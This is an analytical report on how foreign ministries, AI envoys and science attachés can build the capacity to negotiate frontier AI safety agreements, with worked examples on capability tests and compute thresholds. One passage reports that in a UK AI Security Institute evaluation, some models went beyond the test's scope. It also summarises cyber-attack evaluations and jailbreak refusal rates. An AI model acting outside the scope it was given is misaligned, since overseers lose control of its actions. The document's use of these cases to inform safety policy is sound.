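# Foreign ministries and frontier AI: tech envoys, science attachés and the capacity to negotiate on safety

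## What tech envoys, science attachés and AI units are

A foreign ministry conducts a country's relations with other countries through a headquarters in the capital and embassies and consulates abroad. Since 2017, a growing number of these ministries have appointed ambassadors to the technology industry and, more recently, created AI envoys and AI divisions at headquarters. Some also rely on a much older post, the science specialist in the embassy. The people in these jobs handle many subjects, from online speech to semiconductors. Agreements on the safety of the most advanced AI are among the newest of these subjects and the hardest to master.

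### The work of a foreign ministry

The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the 1961 treaty that governs embassies, lists the functions of a diplomatic mission. A mission represents its home state, protects that state's interests and citizens, negotiates with the host government, and finds out by lawful means what is happening in the host country and reports it home. These functions are much older than the treaty. Denza, in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, attributes the treaty's success partly to central rules that had been stable for more than 200 years.

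Headquarters turns the reports into policy and writes the negotiators' instructions. It also tries to coordinate the rest of government, since defence, trade and interior ministries now talk directly to their foreign counterparts. Joe Devanny argues in *Foreign Ministries and Cyber Power*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, that foreign ministries lost their monopoly on such contacts long ago but keep a coordinating role. He also expects them to report on scientific and regulatory developments in AI abroad.

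### Frontier AI and the tests for it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, released or not. A single frontier model can write software, draft a contract and plan a laboratory experiment, whereas some AI systems do only one job, such as reading X-rays. A model that counts as frontier AI this year may not next year, so a treaty with a fixed list of models would soon cover the wrong ones. The companies that train frontier models are called frontier developers. Most of the leading ones are American, and their closest rivals are Chinese.

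Developers train a frontier model on vast amounts of data rather than programming its abilities line by line, so they have to find out afterwards what it can do. A capability evaluation is a structured test for that purpose. Testers might tell a model to break into a simulated company network and record how far it gets, how often and at what cost. The score depends on the tools, time and money they allow it. A failure is therefore weaker evidence than a success, because another team with a better set-up may get more out of the same model.

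AI developers and AI security institutes both test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The institutes are government bodies, and some are called AI safety institutes. The British one is part of the science and technology department, not the Foreign Office, so a diplomat who wants its findings has to get them from colleagues there, who may have promised a company to keep some of them private.

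### Where the old methods fall short

A political officer in an embassy reports by reading the press, calling on ministries and talking to members of parliament. This works for most subjects, but it will not reveal what a developer has learned about a model it has not released. Facts about AI also go out of date quickly. AI is advancing faster than regulation can keep up, according to the Royal Society's *Science diplomacy in an era of disruption* (2025), a joint report with the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The useful measure for a ministry is its tracking lag, the time between when a new capability is first measured and when it appears in a negotiator's brief. With a lag of six months, the brief may describe models that developers have already replaced.

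Representation is awkward for a different reason. An ambassador presents credentials to a head of state, but companies have no equivalent ceremony and no foreign ministry. Ittelson and Rauchbauer's *Tech diplomacy practice in the San Francisco Bay Area* draws on interviews with 37 practitioners of tech diplomacy and their contacts in companies. Company staff complained that they could not work out whom to call in a government, and that some of the diplomats they met had little influence in their own capitals. Diplomats found that company structures were hard to understand and changed without notice, and some went through their embassy in Washington or through American officials to find the right person. The interviews date from about 2023 and covered the technology industry at large, so they are only indirect evidence about frontier developers.

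Two governments may be negotiating limits on models that neither of them built. Both negotiators need to know whether a proposed clause would change anything a developer does, and it may be that neither does. The US government can call in most of the leading developers, but other governments depend on the companies' goodwill, on their own market rules, such as the European Union's, or on what the US chooses to share.

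### The posts

A tech ambassador is a diplomat who deals with technology companies and technology policy rather than with one country. Denmark appointed the first in 2017. *The TechPlomacy Approach*, published by the Office of the Danish Tech Ambassador, gives three reasons for the role: the largest technology companies now matched or surpassed states in economic and political power, policymakers were struggling to keep up, and traditional diplomatic relations no longer seemed enough to keep the government informed.

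An AI envoy is an official whom a government names to represent it abroad on AI, and who may work inside or outside the foreign ministry. The post grew out of the practice of naming special envoys for single subjects, and governments have attached it to very different offices. France's envoy, Anne Bouverot, held talks in Shanghai as the president's special envoy, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Meets with French President's Special Envoy* (2025). In South Africa, the minister in the Presidency for women, youth and persons with disabilities announced Mariéme Jamme as envoy, according to SAnews's *South Africa appoints Mariéme Jamme as AI special envoy* (2026).

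The first Dutch envoy, Harry Verweij, described himself as a diplomat "learning something completely new". In an interview with the Government of the Netherlands, he said of AI, "I try not to focus on the technology itself", and that its geopolitical implications interested him more. This approach is defensible as long as someone supporting the envoy does focus on the technology.

A science attaché is a specialist in science or technology on the staff of an embassy or consulate. The first American one was Charles Stiles, a zoologist in Berlin in 1898. Lisle recounts in *The Origins, Work, and Legacy of the World War I Science Attachés* that Stiles's task was to investigate German claims that American pork carried disease. The United States has regularly sent such specialists abroad since 1950. The National Research Council's *The Pervasive Role of Science, Technology, and Health in Foreign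 Policy* (1999) puts early warning first among their activities, which means alerting the embassy and Washington to problems and opportunities that new developments bring.

An AI unit is a standing division or team for AI inside a foreign ministry. South Korea has an early example. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ministry of Foreign Affairs Launches AI Diplomacy Division* (2025) lists the new division's responsibilities as AI strategy, partnerships with countries such as the United States, and talks in the UN, the G7 and G20 and other forums. The ministry set it up as a temporary unit, but it was still operating a year later, when its director met the head of Japan's Economic Diplomacy Strategy Division in Tokyo (South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The First ROK-Japan Foreign Ministries' AI Working Level Meeting Held*, 2026).

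Titles are a poor guide to what these posts involve, so anyone comparing them has to look at the mandate and the reporting line. Ireland has had an "AI Ambassador", Patricia Scanlon, but the Government of Ireland's *Minister Troy appoints Ireland's first Artificial Intelligence Ambassador* describes a domestic job, leading a national conversation about AI and encouraging businesses to adopt it responsibly. Ittelson and Rauchbauer found tech diplomats with the titles ambassador-at-large, digital ambassador, tech attaché, and consul for tech and innovation. Governments choose the title to signal weight to companies, and it need not match the holder's diplomatic rank. The holder may report to a trade, science or education ministry rather than the foreign ministry.

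### Tech, cyber and science diplomacy

The names for the field are used just as loosely. Ittelson and Rauchbauer adopt a usage in which digital diplomacy is any diplomacy that involves digital technology, and tech diplomacy is the part in which governments deal with technology companies. Cyber diplomacy concerns security, meaning how states may behave in computer networks and how they cooperate against cybercrime. Science diplomacy is the older and wider field that connects science and diplomacy, and the Royal Society counts technology diplomacy as one of its branches. But Eugenio Garcia, Brazil's tech diplomat in San Francisco at the time, used "tech diplomacy" as the umbrella term for nearly all of these, and Truby, Dahdal and colleagues (2026), in *Diplomacy in the age of AI*, have since proposed a separate definition of "AI diplomacy".

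The labels matter less than the subjects ministries assign to these posts and units. Ittelson and Rauchbauer counted words in six national strategies for digital foreign policy. Australia's 2021 strategy contains "cyber" 479 times. Denmark's 2021 strategy, by far the shortest of the six at about 4,000 words, contains "tech" 77 times and "artificial intelligence" once. Britain's 2023 strategy contains "artificial intelligence" 55 times in about 15,000 words. Word counts are a crude measure, but these fit the history of tech diplomacy. Its pioneers built their posts around social media platforms, privacy and disinformation, and added frontier AI later.

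AI safety draws on all three traditions. Tech diplomacy contributes contacts with companies. Cyber diplomacy contributes about twenty years of formal talks, which Devanny says have produced a set of voluntary norms and an emerging agreement that international law applies online. He wants ministries to run their cyber and AI diplomacy as closely together as possible. The two fields overlap, since one of the standard tests of a frontier model is whether it can break into a network.

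One part of science diplomacy is the use of scientific advice to inform foreign policy, which the Royal Society and its American partner called "science in diplomacy" in 2010. In their 2025 report, the two organisations replaced the 2010 framework with a simpler one and warned against blurring the roles of scientist and diplomat, since each takes years of training. A ministry will rarely find one recruit who is both a diplomat and a machine-learning researcher.

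### What there is to negotiate

"Negotiating on AI safety" can refer to any of the following:

- shared tests, where governments run the same capability evaluations or accept one another's results
- risk thresholds, the level of a dangerous capability at which a developer or government must act, for example by adding safeguards or holding back a release
- incident reporting, meaning who warns whom, and how fast, when a model causes serious harm or nearly does
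- access to models, both for government testers before release and for countries that want to use the strongest systems
- verification of limits, the means by which one side checks that the other is keeping a promise about what it trains or deploys

These items depend on one another. A threshold only works if both sides trust the test for it, and they have to rely on good faith if nobody can check a limit. Verification is probably the hardest item. Inspectors can count missiles, but a trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy, so negotiators have to look for something easier to observe, such as large data centres. Access is already an issue. Verweij told the Government of the Netherlands that countries are making strategic decisions about access to the most advanced models, and that at this point AI becomes a matter of power and security.

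Incident reporting looks like the easiest place to start, and the United States and China have started there. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, with a dialogue on AI to follow in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that each government should be able to alert the other quickly when one of its models is involved in a serious incident. In mid-November, public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

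Later that month the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but again neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Leaders can agree on a principle at a summit, but someone who understands the models then has to write down what counts as an incident or a human decision.

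### The Oxford diagnosis

The Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab, a university programme under Reed Schuler and Lucia Velasco, holds that too few people in these roles have the backing they need. According to the Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab*, international work on advanced AI lacks the capacity and support that nuclear security, climate and trade diplomacy built up over decades: experienced practitioners, strong networks of experts, regular informal exchange, established venues for negotiation, and institutional memory. The Lab gives no figures for the comparison, and it has an interest in the gap it describes because it offers governments briefings, round tables and help in preserving knowledge through handovers.

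The evidence so far partly supports the Lab. South Korea's division began as a temporary unit, and the Dutch envoy is new to the subject. The picture is less bleak for venues and networks. Denmark and Australia lead a network of cyber and tech ambassadors whose annual retreat draws more than 30 countries, according to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy*, and Ittelson and Rauchbauer cite a tally of 63 government institutions with a presence in the Bay Area. But most of that activity concerns technology in general, and a consulate does not learn what an unreleased model can do by helping start-ups find investors.

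If the Lab is right, it is still unclear whether posts and people can close the gap. A ministry can hire practitioners, keep them in the job and have them keep written records, and older fields offer models for doing this. But appointing people does not give it access to a developer's test results. Whether diplomats can follow frontier AI closely enough to negotiate on its safety depends both on the competence a ministry can build for itself and on the information that companies and AI security institutes are willing to give it in time.

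## What a negotiator on AI safety needs to know, and how quickly it goes out of date

Nobody has to be able to train a model in order to negotiate about one. Some knowledge has to be in the negotiator's own head, though, either because there is no time to ask or because someone without it would not realise there was anything to ask. An adviser can supply the rest. For the five items that governments can negotiate, the division runs roughly like this:

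| Item | What the negotiator must understand personally | What an adviser can supply | The mistake that ignorance causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tests | A score depends on the tools, budget and safeguards as well as the model, and a failure proves little | Which tests still separate strong models from weak ones | Accepting the other side's results without fixing the set-up |
| Risk thresholds | The thing measured only stands in for the danger, and somebody bears the burden of proof when results are unclear | A defensible figure, its margin of error and its likely lifetime | A fixed number that dangerous models soon pass beneath |
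| Incident reporting | Which event starts the clock, and who has to report | Severity scales, past cases, the records worth keeping | A duty that a government can meet by staying silent |
| Access to models | The public version and the version without safeguards give different results | How long testing takes and how to keep the model secure | Winning access to a version that refuses the test |
| Verification of limits | Outsiders can observe chips and data centres but not the copying of a file | Detection methods, their cost and their rate of false alarms | A limit that nobody can check |

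### Why these things and not others

A model's test scores depend heavily on the set-up and the choice of test. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the consultancy had the models try to break into a live network, only Anthropic's Claude Mythos succeeded. A cheap piece of added software then closed the gap between the models. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the OpenAI model of that name scored 100% on a public hacking test called ExploitBench, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives its success rate on another set of tests as 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, with none solved in the top category. Two delegations could honestly describe this model in opposite terms. A clause on accepting each other's results therefore has to specify the set-up and who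 replaces the test when it goes out of date.

The wording of a threshold can change how strict it is. OpenAI gives its "Critical" rating for hacking to a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. A requirement that applies when a developer cannot rule out a capability is much stricter than one that applies when somebody has demonstrated it. The two can look like alternative phrasings in a draft text, and a negotiator might trade one for the other without noticing the difference.

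A case from the summer of 2026 shows how much an incident-reporting clause has to settle. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs, with internet access deliberately switched on. Some of the models went beyond the scope of the test. OpenAI dates the start of the evaluation to 25 July and AISI's warning to the company to 3 August, and counts 19 events, two of them involving an OpenAI model. If a treaty had required notice within 72 hours, whether AISI met the deadline would depend on whether the clock started with the first event, with its discovery, or when staff were sure what had happened. The parties might also disagree about whether the 19 events were one incident or several. A clause that put the duty only on developers would not have covered this case, because a government body was running the test.

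A government negotiating access to a model needs to specify which version it will test. If it gets only the public version, it will mostly measure how often the model refuses rather than what it can do. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests when OpenAI tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The government also has to settle what its testers may pass on. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR thought that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal, and a foreign ministry without an access agreement is in the same position.

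An adviser's facts help most with verification. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Inspectors checking a limit on large training runs would thus work mostly in two countries. But the same newsletter describes a test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download), built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Inspectors cannot recall a file that thousands of people have already copied. GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a list of one researcher's findings. A limit that covered only closed models would therefore leave out competitors about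 half a year behind them.

### A worked example: a threshold on training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips carry out to train a model. A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 67 trillion tokens needs about 2 × 10^26 operations.

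Training compute appeals to negotiators because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when there is no model to test, and because large amounts of it require large data centres. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

An imaginary treaty might require each government to notify the other before one of its developers trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. If, on the day of signature, it takes at least 2 × 10^26 operations to produce a model that can break into a well-defended company network, then training any such model would exceed the threshold by at least a factor of two.

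The margin shrinks as developers find better training methods and choose better data, because they can reach the same ability with fewer operations. If the requirement falls by a factor g each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

and it drops below the threshold T when t = ln(C₀/T) / ln(g). If the requirement halves every year, the dangerous model slips under the line after exactly one year. If it falls to a third every year, this takes about seven and a half months. After three years the requirement is 2.5 × 10^25 operations in the slower case and about 7.4 × 10^24 in the faster one, less than a thirteenth of the threshold. Both rates are assumptions chosen for the arithmetic, but any steady improvement empties the clause eventually.

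The mistake would be hard to spot because the number of notifications would probably rise. Bogaart and colleagues report that yearly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have been growing about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so more developers would be able to afford training runs above 10^26 operations. An official who judged the treaty by counting notifications would think it was working. But a developer could train a model with the ability that worried the negotiators in a run below that threshold, without having to notify anyone.

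Developers could also get round the figure without any general progress. They could train a small model on the answers of a large one, or start from an open-weight model and count only the operations they added. They could also use the compute after training, by letting the finished model work longer on each problem. Whether the clause covers these methods depends on how it defines "training", and a generalist might well leave that definition to the lawyers.

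Setting the threshold lower at the start would help, but it would also catch many models that nobody has reason to worry about. With the compute requirement falling to a third each year, a threshold that still caught the dangerous model after four years would have to start at about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a fortieth of the figure in the treaty. It would be better to put the figure in an annex that a technical committee can revise, and to add a capability evaluation as a second trigger. Compute would then be used for early warning, which it does well.

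An adviser can estimate g, but two advisers may well give different estimates. The negotiator has to know that g exists and ask what happens to the text if g is higher than expected.

### How fast the knowledge ages

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The estimate is the slope of a straight line fitted to the 13 reasoning models that held the record when they came out. The slope for the older kind of model was 6 points a year.

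A negotiator who learned the state of the art at one annual summit and read nothing further would be 14 points behind at the next, and one whose knowledge was six months old would be 7 points behind. By comparison, the best score among the older, non-reasoning models rose by about 11 points in the nearly two years between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

Postings last much longer than the gap between summits. Pérez-Hernández writes in *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents* that diplomats usually rotate every three to four years and take most of their knowledge with them. At 14 points a year, frontier models' scores would rise 42 to 56 points over such a posting. This roughly fits the past record. GPT-4 scored 126 on its release in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, a rise of 48 points in three years and eight months. But progress sped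 up partway through that period, so even a diplomat who took up a post in March 2023 knowing the trend at the time would have expected a rise of only about 22 points.

The rate of progress may be changing again. Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's previous record of 169 by 5 points, which is more than four months of progress at the September rate. The trend line predicted about 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174, so the new score is at the very top of the expected range. Bogaart and colleagues rightly call it "just one data point". Epoch AI first scored GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September, so a single model's score can change by 3 points in two months.

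The index does not measure danger, which depends on a model's particular abilities, its safeguards, who can use it and how well the targets defend themselves. Zero on the scale does not mean "harmless", and a rise of 14 points does not mean a model is 14% more capable or more dangerous. A single score also combines very different strengths. In September GPT-6 Astra led the overall index and set a record in mathematics, but on software engineering it was 3 points behind Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI. A high score does not guarantee good work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. A ministry can use the index to estimate roughly how out of date a brief is, but it has to find out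 separately what has changed.

### The British network tests

AISI's tests are a better guide to the danger from hacking than the index is, and their results changed more in 2026 than the index would suggest. In December 2025 AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. According to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*, success on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. Models had also completed some expert-level challenges. An official who wrote a brief from that report had good evidence, but it was soon out of date.

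In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and takes human professionals about 20 hours. Mythos finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*.

AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy had stronger controls than earlier networks and, unlike them, no weak path deliberately planted for the model to find.

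AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke in on every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

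The test conditions belong in any brief that cites this result:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the runs do not represent what a member of the public could do with the released versions.
- No security team was watching the network or responding to the attack.
- An error in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains.
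- The version of GPT-6.2 Astra that AISI tested, from 10 to 13 November, was a pre-release one.

These conditions, especially the lack of defenders, limit what the test can show about real companies. They weaken the comparison between models much less, because GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network and failed. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, and Epoch AI had scored GPT-6 Astra by 16 September. Astra was 4 points ahead of Sol on the index as it then stood. A diplomat following only the index would have seen an ordinary improvement, but the success rate on this one test rose from zero to 100%.

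The two networks differ in too many ways to show how fast models are improving. AISI has tried to estimate the rate by measuring the length of cyber task a model can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The November figure implies growth of about 2.8 times in a year and the February figure almost 6 times. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, and it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump. A negotiator who relied on the November estimate of annual growth would have been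 out by a factor of about two within three months.

### Generalists and specialists

Harry Verweij, the Dutch AI envoy, tries not to focus on the technology itself. This approach is more defensible than it may first appear, because bargaining skill lasts longer than technical knowledge. If knowledge of frontier models goes out of date this fast, an engineer who joined a foreign ministry in 2023 and stopped doing research has much the same catching up to do as everyone else.

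Much of what governments bargain over is also not technical. Verweij told the Government of the Netherlands that no country can shape the future of AI on its own, and that the Netherlands has to understand where it can make a real contribution, such as through its semiconductor industry around Eindhoven. To use that kind of leverage, an envoy needs to know what other governments want and fear, but very little about how a model learns. Verweij also pointed out that AI systems increasingly behave in ways their developers cannot fully explain, so even the best experts have gaps in their understanding.

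Pérez-Hernández, a diplomat who advised on the UN resolution that set up a scientific panel on AI, adds that political judgement includes knowing when to concede and when an ambiguous phrase will help. He thinks trust comes from years of knowing someone. He expects AI agents to take over much of the monitoring and preparation, which would make technical briefings easier to produce and further strengthen the generalist's position. He also warns that diplomats who rely on these tools may lose their ability to analyse, and that using them for confidential work raises security problems.

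Specialists reply that an adviser can only answer the questions somebody asks. In the compute example, the parties agree on a number without objection and move on to something that looks harder, so a generalist sees no reason to stop and call the technical team. Ambiguity is also a risk. A vague phrase about sovereignty may satisfy both sides, but vague test conditions favour whichever side understands the tests. And when two advisers disagree, or the only one available works for a developer, a negotiator who does not understand the subject can only decide based on whom they trust.

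The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of knowledge. Scores, prices, growth rates and the names of the leading models changed several times in 2026, but the principles in the table's column for the negotiator hardly changed. A failed test was weak evidence in December 2025 and still is, and compute was never the same thing as danger. A capable generalist can learn these principles and rely on them for a whole posting, while specialists supply the current figures and the date of each test. On this view, Verweij needs to understand what a score is but can safely leave the latest scores to his staff.

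That compromise is weakest for thresholds and verification, where changing one word can undo a clause and the negotiator may have only minutes to notice. The case for a specialist is stronger there, and a generalist should not agree to the text without one available to consult. For incident reporting and access, the harder part is usually persuading a government or company to share something it would rather keep to itself, and an experienced diplomat is likely to do that better than an engineer.

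## Choosing the post, its mandate and its place in government

A government that wants someone to negotiate on AI safety has to decide what the job is, how much authority it carries and where in government to put it. The Netherlands, France, South Korea, China, Australia, South Africa and Ireland have created eight posts, two of them in France, that are relevant to this work or sound as if they are. Three of the holders have been ambassadors for AI and three have been special envoys (Harry Verweij of the Netherlands has been both), but hardly any two do the same work.

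### Eight posts in seven countries

Patricia Scanlon, Ireland's first AI ambassador, had only domestic duties. A junior minister for trade promotion and company regulation appointed her in 2022, and the government described work with young people, including a national youth assembly on AI, as a key part of the role.

Clara Chappaz has a similar title but a very different job. France made her ambassador for digital affairs and AI by a decree of 10 December 2025, cited in a decision about her by the French transparency authority (HATVP, 2026). She had been the minister for the same subjects until October, and she took over the foreign ministry post from Henri Verdier, according to ActuIA's *Clara Chappaz*. Paris Blockchain Week's speaker biography, *Clara Chappaz*, describes her as responsible for French positions in talks at the G7, the G20, the UN and the OECD. A conference biography is weak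 evidence of a legal mandate, but this one fits what Verdier did. He worked on international law in cyberspace at the UN and led a working group on global AI governance before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, according to *Quel ambassadeur pour le numérique en 2025 ?* (2025), a study of the post by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique.

Harry Verweij was already travelling as Dutch Ambassador-at-Large for AI in April 2026, before the government had a strategy for him to carry out. *Visit by Ambassador-at-Large for AI, H.E. Harry Verweij* (Netherlands and You, 2026) records that on a visit to Singapore he met officials from the foreign, defence and digital ministries and the media regulator. The Dutch ministers for foreign affairs, foreign trade and the digital economy submitted the strategy to parliament on 3 July. Verweij, by then Special Envoy on AI, told the Government of the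 Netherlands that his daily work is to implement it.

France's special envoy, Anne Bouverot, was at first responsible only for organising the Paris summit, and the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* introduces her as the president's envoy for that task. The post continued after the summit, and Tokyo Forum's *Anne Bouverot* (2026) lists her as the president's special envoy for AI.

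South Africa's envoy, Mariéme Jamme, has an honorary, non-executive role. On paper, she is to serve as the country's global representative and adviser on technology diplomacy and AI governance, but it is unclear whether she represents the country or a single department. On 6 July 2026 SAnews, the government news agency, called her "the country's" special envoy. A version revised the next day, SAnews' *DWYPD appoints Mariéme Jamme as AI special envoy* (2026), calls her the envoy of the department for women, youth and persons with disabilities. When President Cyril Ramaphosa visited Silicon Valley in November, another minister, Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, told reporters how the government would follow up its new AI partnerships. Ramaphosa had given officials 90 days to move from talk to implementation, according to SAnews' *Government will align existing AI initiatives for tangible outcomes* (2026).

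The other three posts are ordinary parts of a foreign ministry. South Korea set up its AI diplomacy division in February 2025, having hosted three international conferences on AI or with AI as a theme over the previous year. The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Foreign Affairs Establishes 'International AI Diplomacy Division'* names Shin Dong-min as its first head and reports that the division will work with other Korean ministries as well as abroad. China's foreign ministry has a Coordinator for AI Affairs, a post Sun Xiaobo held in August 2026, according to the ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs Attends...* (2026). At a conference in Xi'an that month, Sun backed the UN as the main channel for governing AI.

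Australia has the oldest of the three posts. It appointed an Ambassador for Cyber Affairs in 2017 and added "critical technology" to the title in 2020. Jessica Hunter held the post in July 2026, after Tobias Feakin and Brendan Dowling.

### Four tests of a post

To conduct a negotiation rather than mainly give speeches, the holder of the post needs authority to negotiate, staff to command, access to the minister, and the ability to stay on after a change of government.

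Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an envoy normally has to produce a document called full powers to commit their state to a binding treaty, while presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers do not. Most international texts on AI are political declarations that do not require full powers. For these, the envoy's written instructions matter more, because they determine which wording the envoy may accept on the spot and which must be referred to the capital.

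An envoy should be able to assign work to staff rather than ask other offices for favours, and to get a decision from the minister within a day or so during a negotiation. The post is likely to outlast a government if it has a legal basis, a budget line and a place on the organisation chart, but is vulnerable if it depends on one politician's interest.

| Post | Negotiate? | Command staff? | Reach the minister? | Outlast a change of government? |
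|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch AI envoy | Partly; the extent of his authority is unclear | Unclear | Probably, but three ministers share the strategy | Unclear; the strategy does not mention the post |
| French president's AI envoy | Yes, for the president | Unclear | Yes, the president himself | Doubtful |
| French ambassador for digital affairs and AI | Yes | Yes, a team of about seven in 2025 | With difficulty | Yes; the role survived the change of president in 2017 |
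| South Korean AI division | Yes, at working level | Yes | Only through the hierarchy | Yes, in 2025, despite its temporary status |
| Chinese Coordinator for AI Affairs | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Hardly applies in a one-party state |
| Australian ambassador for cyber and critical technology | Yes | Unclear | Probably | Yes, in 2022 |
| South African envoy | No | Probably not | Yes, but not the foreign minister | Doubtful |
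| Irish AI ambassador | No | Probably not | Yes, a junior enterprise minister | Unclear |

The many "unclear" entries are a practical problem for other governments. A diplomat with a draft clause on incident reporting can't tell from public documents whether Verweij has the authority to agree to it or anyone to check it. Publishing the mandate and the reporting line would take the Dutch ministry very little effort.

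Verdier, the French ambassador, had a proper mandate and a team but struggled for influence within government. His office answered to the ministry's secretary-general, but he was one of about twenty ambassadors for particular themes, and Renaissance Numérique found that other directorates often paid him little attention. Some bypassed him on cybersecurity and disinformation. He gained influence slowly, as officials who knew that his public statements committed France learned to consult him beforehand.

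South Korea's division has survived a change of government despite its temporary status. Voters elected a president from the opposition in June 2025, less than four months after the division opened, and the division was still meeting its Japanese counterparts in 2026. Its usefulness to ministers of either party may have protected it better than a decree would have. Australia's post also survived a change of government in 2022, and Feakin stayed until the following year.

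### Foreign ministry or head of government

An envoy of the president or prime minister can get meetings with foreign officials and settle disputes at home. China's vice foreign minister received Bouverot in Shanghai, and Bouverot's link to the Élysée, the French president's office, gives her influence that a foreign ministry official would have to earn. Ministries that disagree about a clause also have to listen to someone who speaks for the head of government. Kenya also put its technology envoy in the president's office.

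The same arrangement can weaken the foreign ministry. Renaissance Numérique praised the Élysée for leading on the Paris summit, but concluded that this had reduced the digital ambassador's influence and left him mainly with a working group. A foreign government could also be unsure whether Bouverot or Chappaz speaks for France on a given point, and could take its request to whichever seems more sympathetic.

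A leader's envoy may also lose the post when the leader leaves office. President Emmanuel Macron's term ends in May 2027, and the constitution bars him from a third consecutive term. His successor may keep Bouverot, replace her or abolish the post. If she leaves, France will lose her contacts unless someone has passed them on to officials who are staying.

Foreign ministries are built for continuity, with embassies, treaty lawyers, secure communications and a habit of recording what was agreed. An ambassador also joins existing networks of counterparts. France helped to organise one for Europe's digital ambassadors, who meet formally twice a year and talk informally every two months. A core of six or seven countries coordinates every week. Someone in a president's office might join such a group, but that office is unlikely to keep the group's files for ten years.

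The main weakness of the foreign ministry is that the technical knowledge is usually somewhere else. Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes (2026), in *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy*, studied Britain, Denmark, France and Singapore for the Dutch foreign ministry in April, three months before the Dutch strategy came out. They work at Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations. In none of the four countries does the foreign ministry lead on AI policy:

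- Britain's science and technology department, the home of its AI security institute, is in charge.
- Denmark's digital ministry wrote the 2024 AI strategy, which covers international matters only briefly, towards the end.
- France divides its strategy among three ministries, and its testing institute coordinates existing bodies without being a legal body of its own.
- Singapore's Smart Nation office, under the digital ministry, oversees even the international AI strategy.

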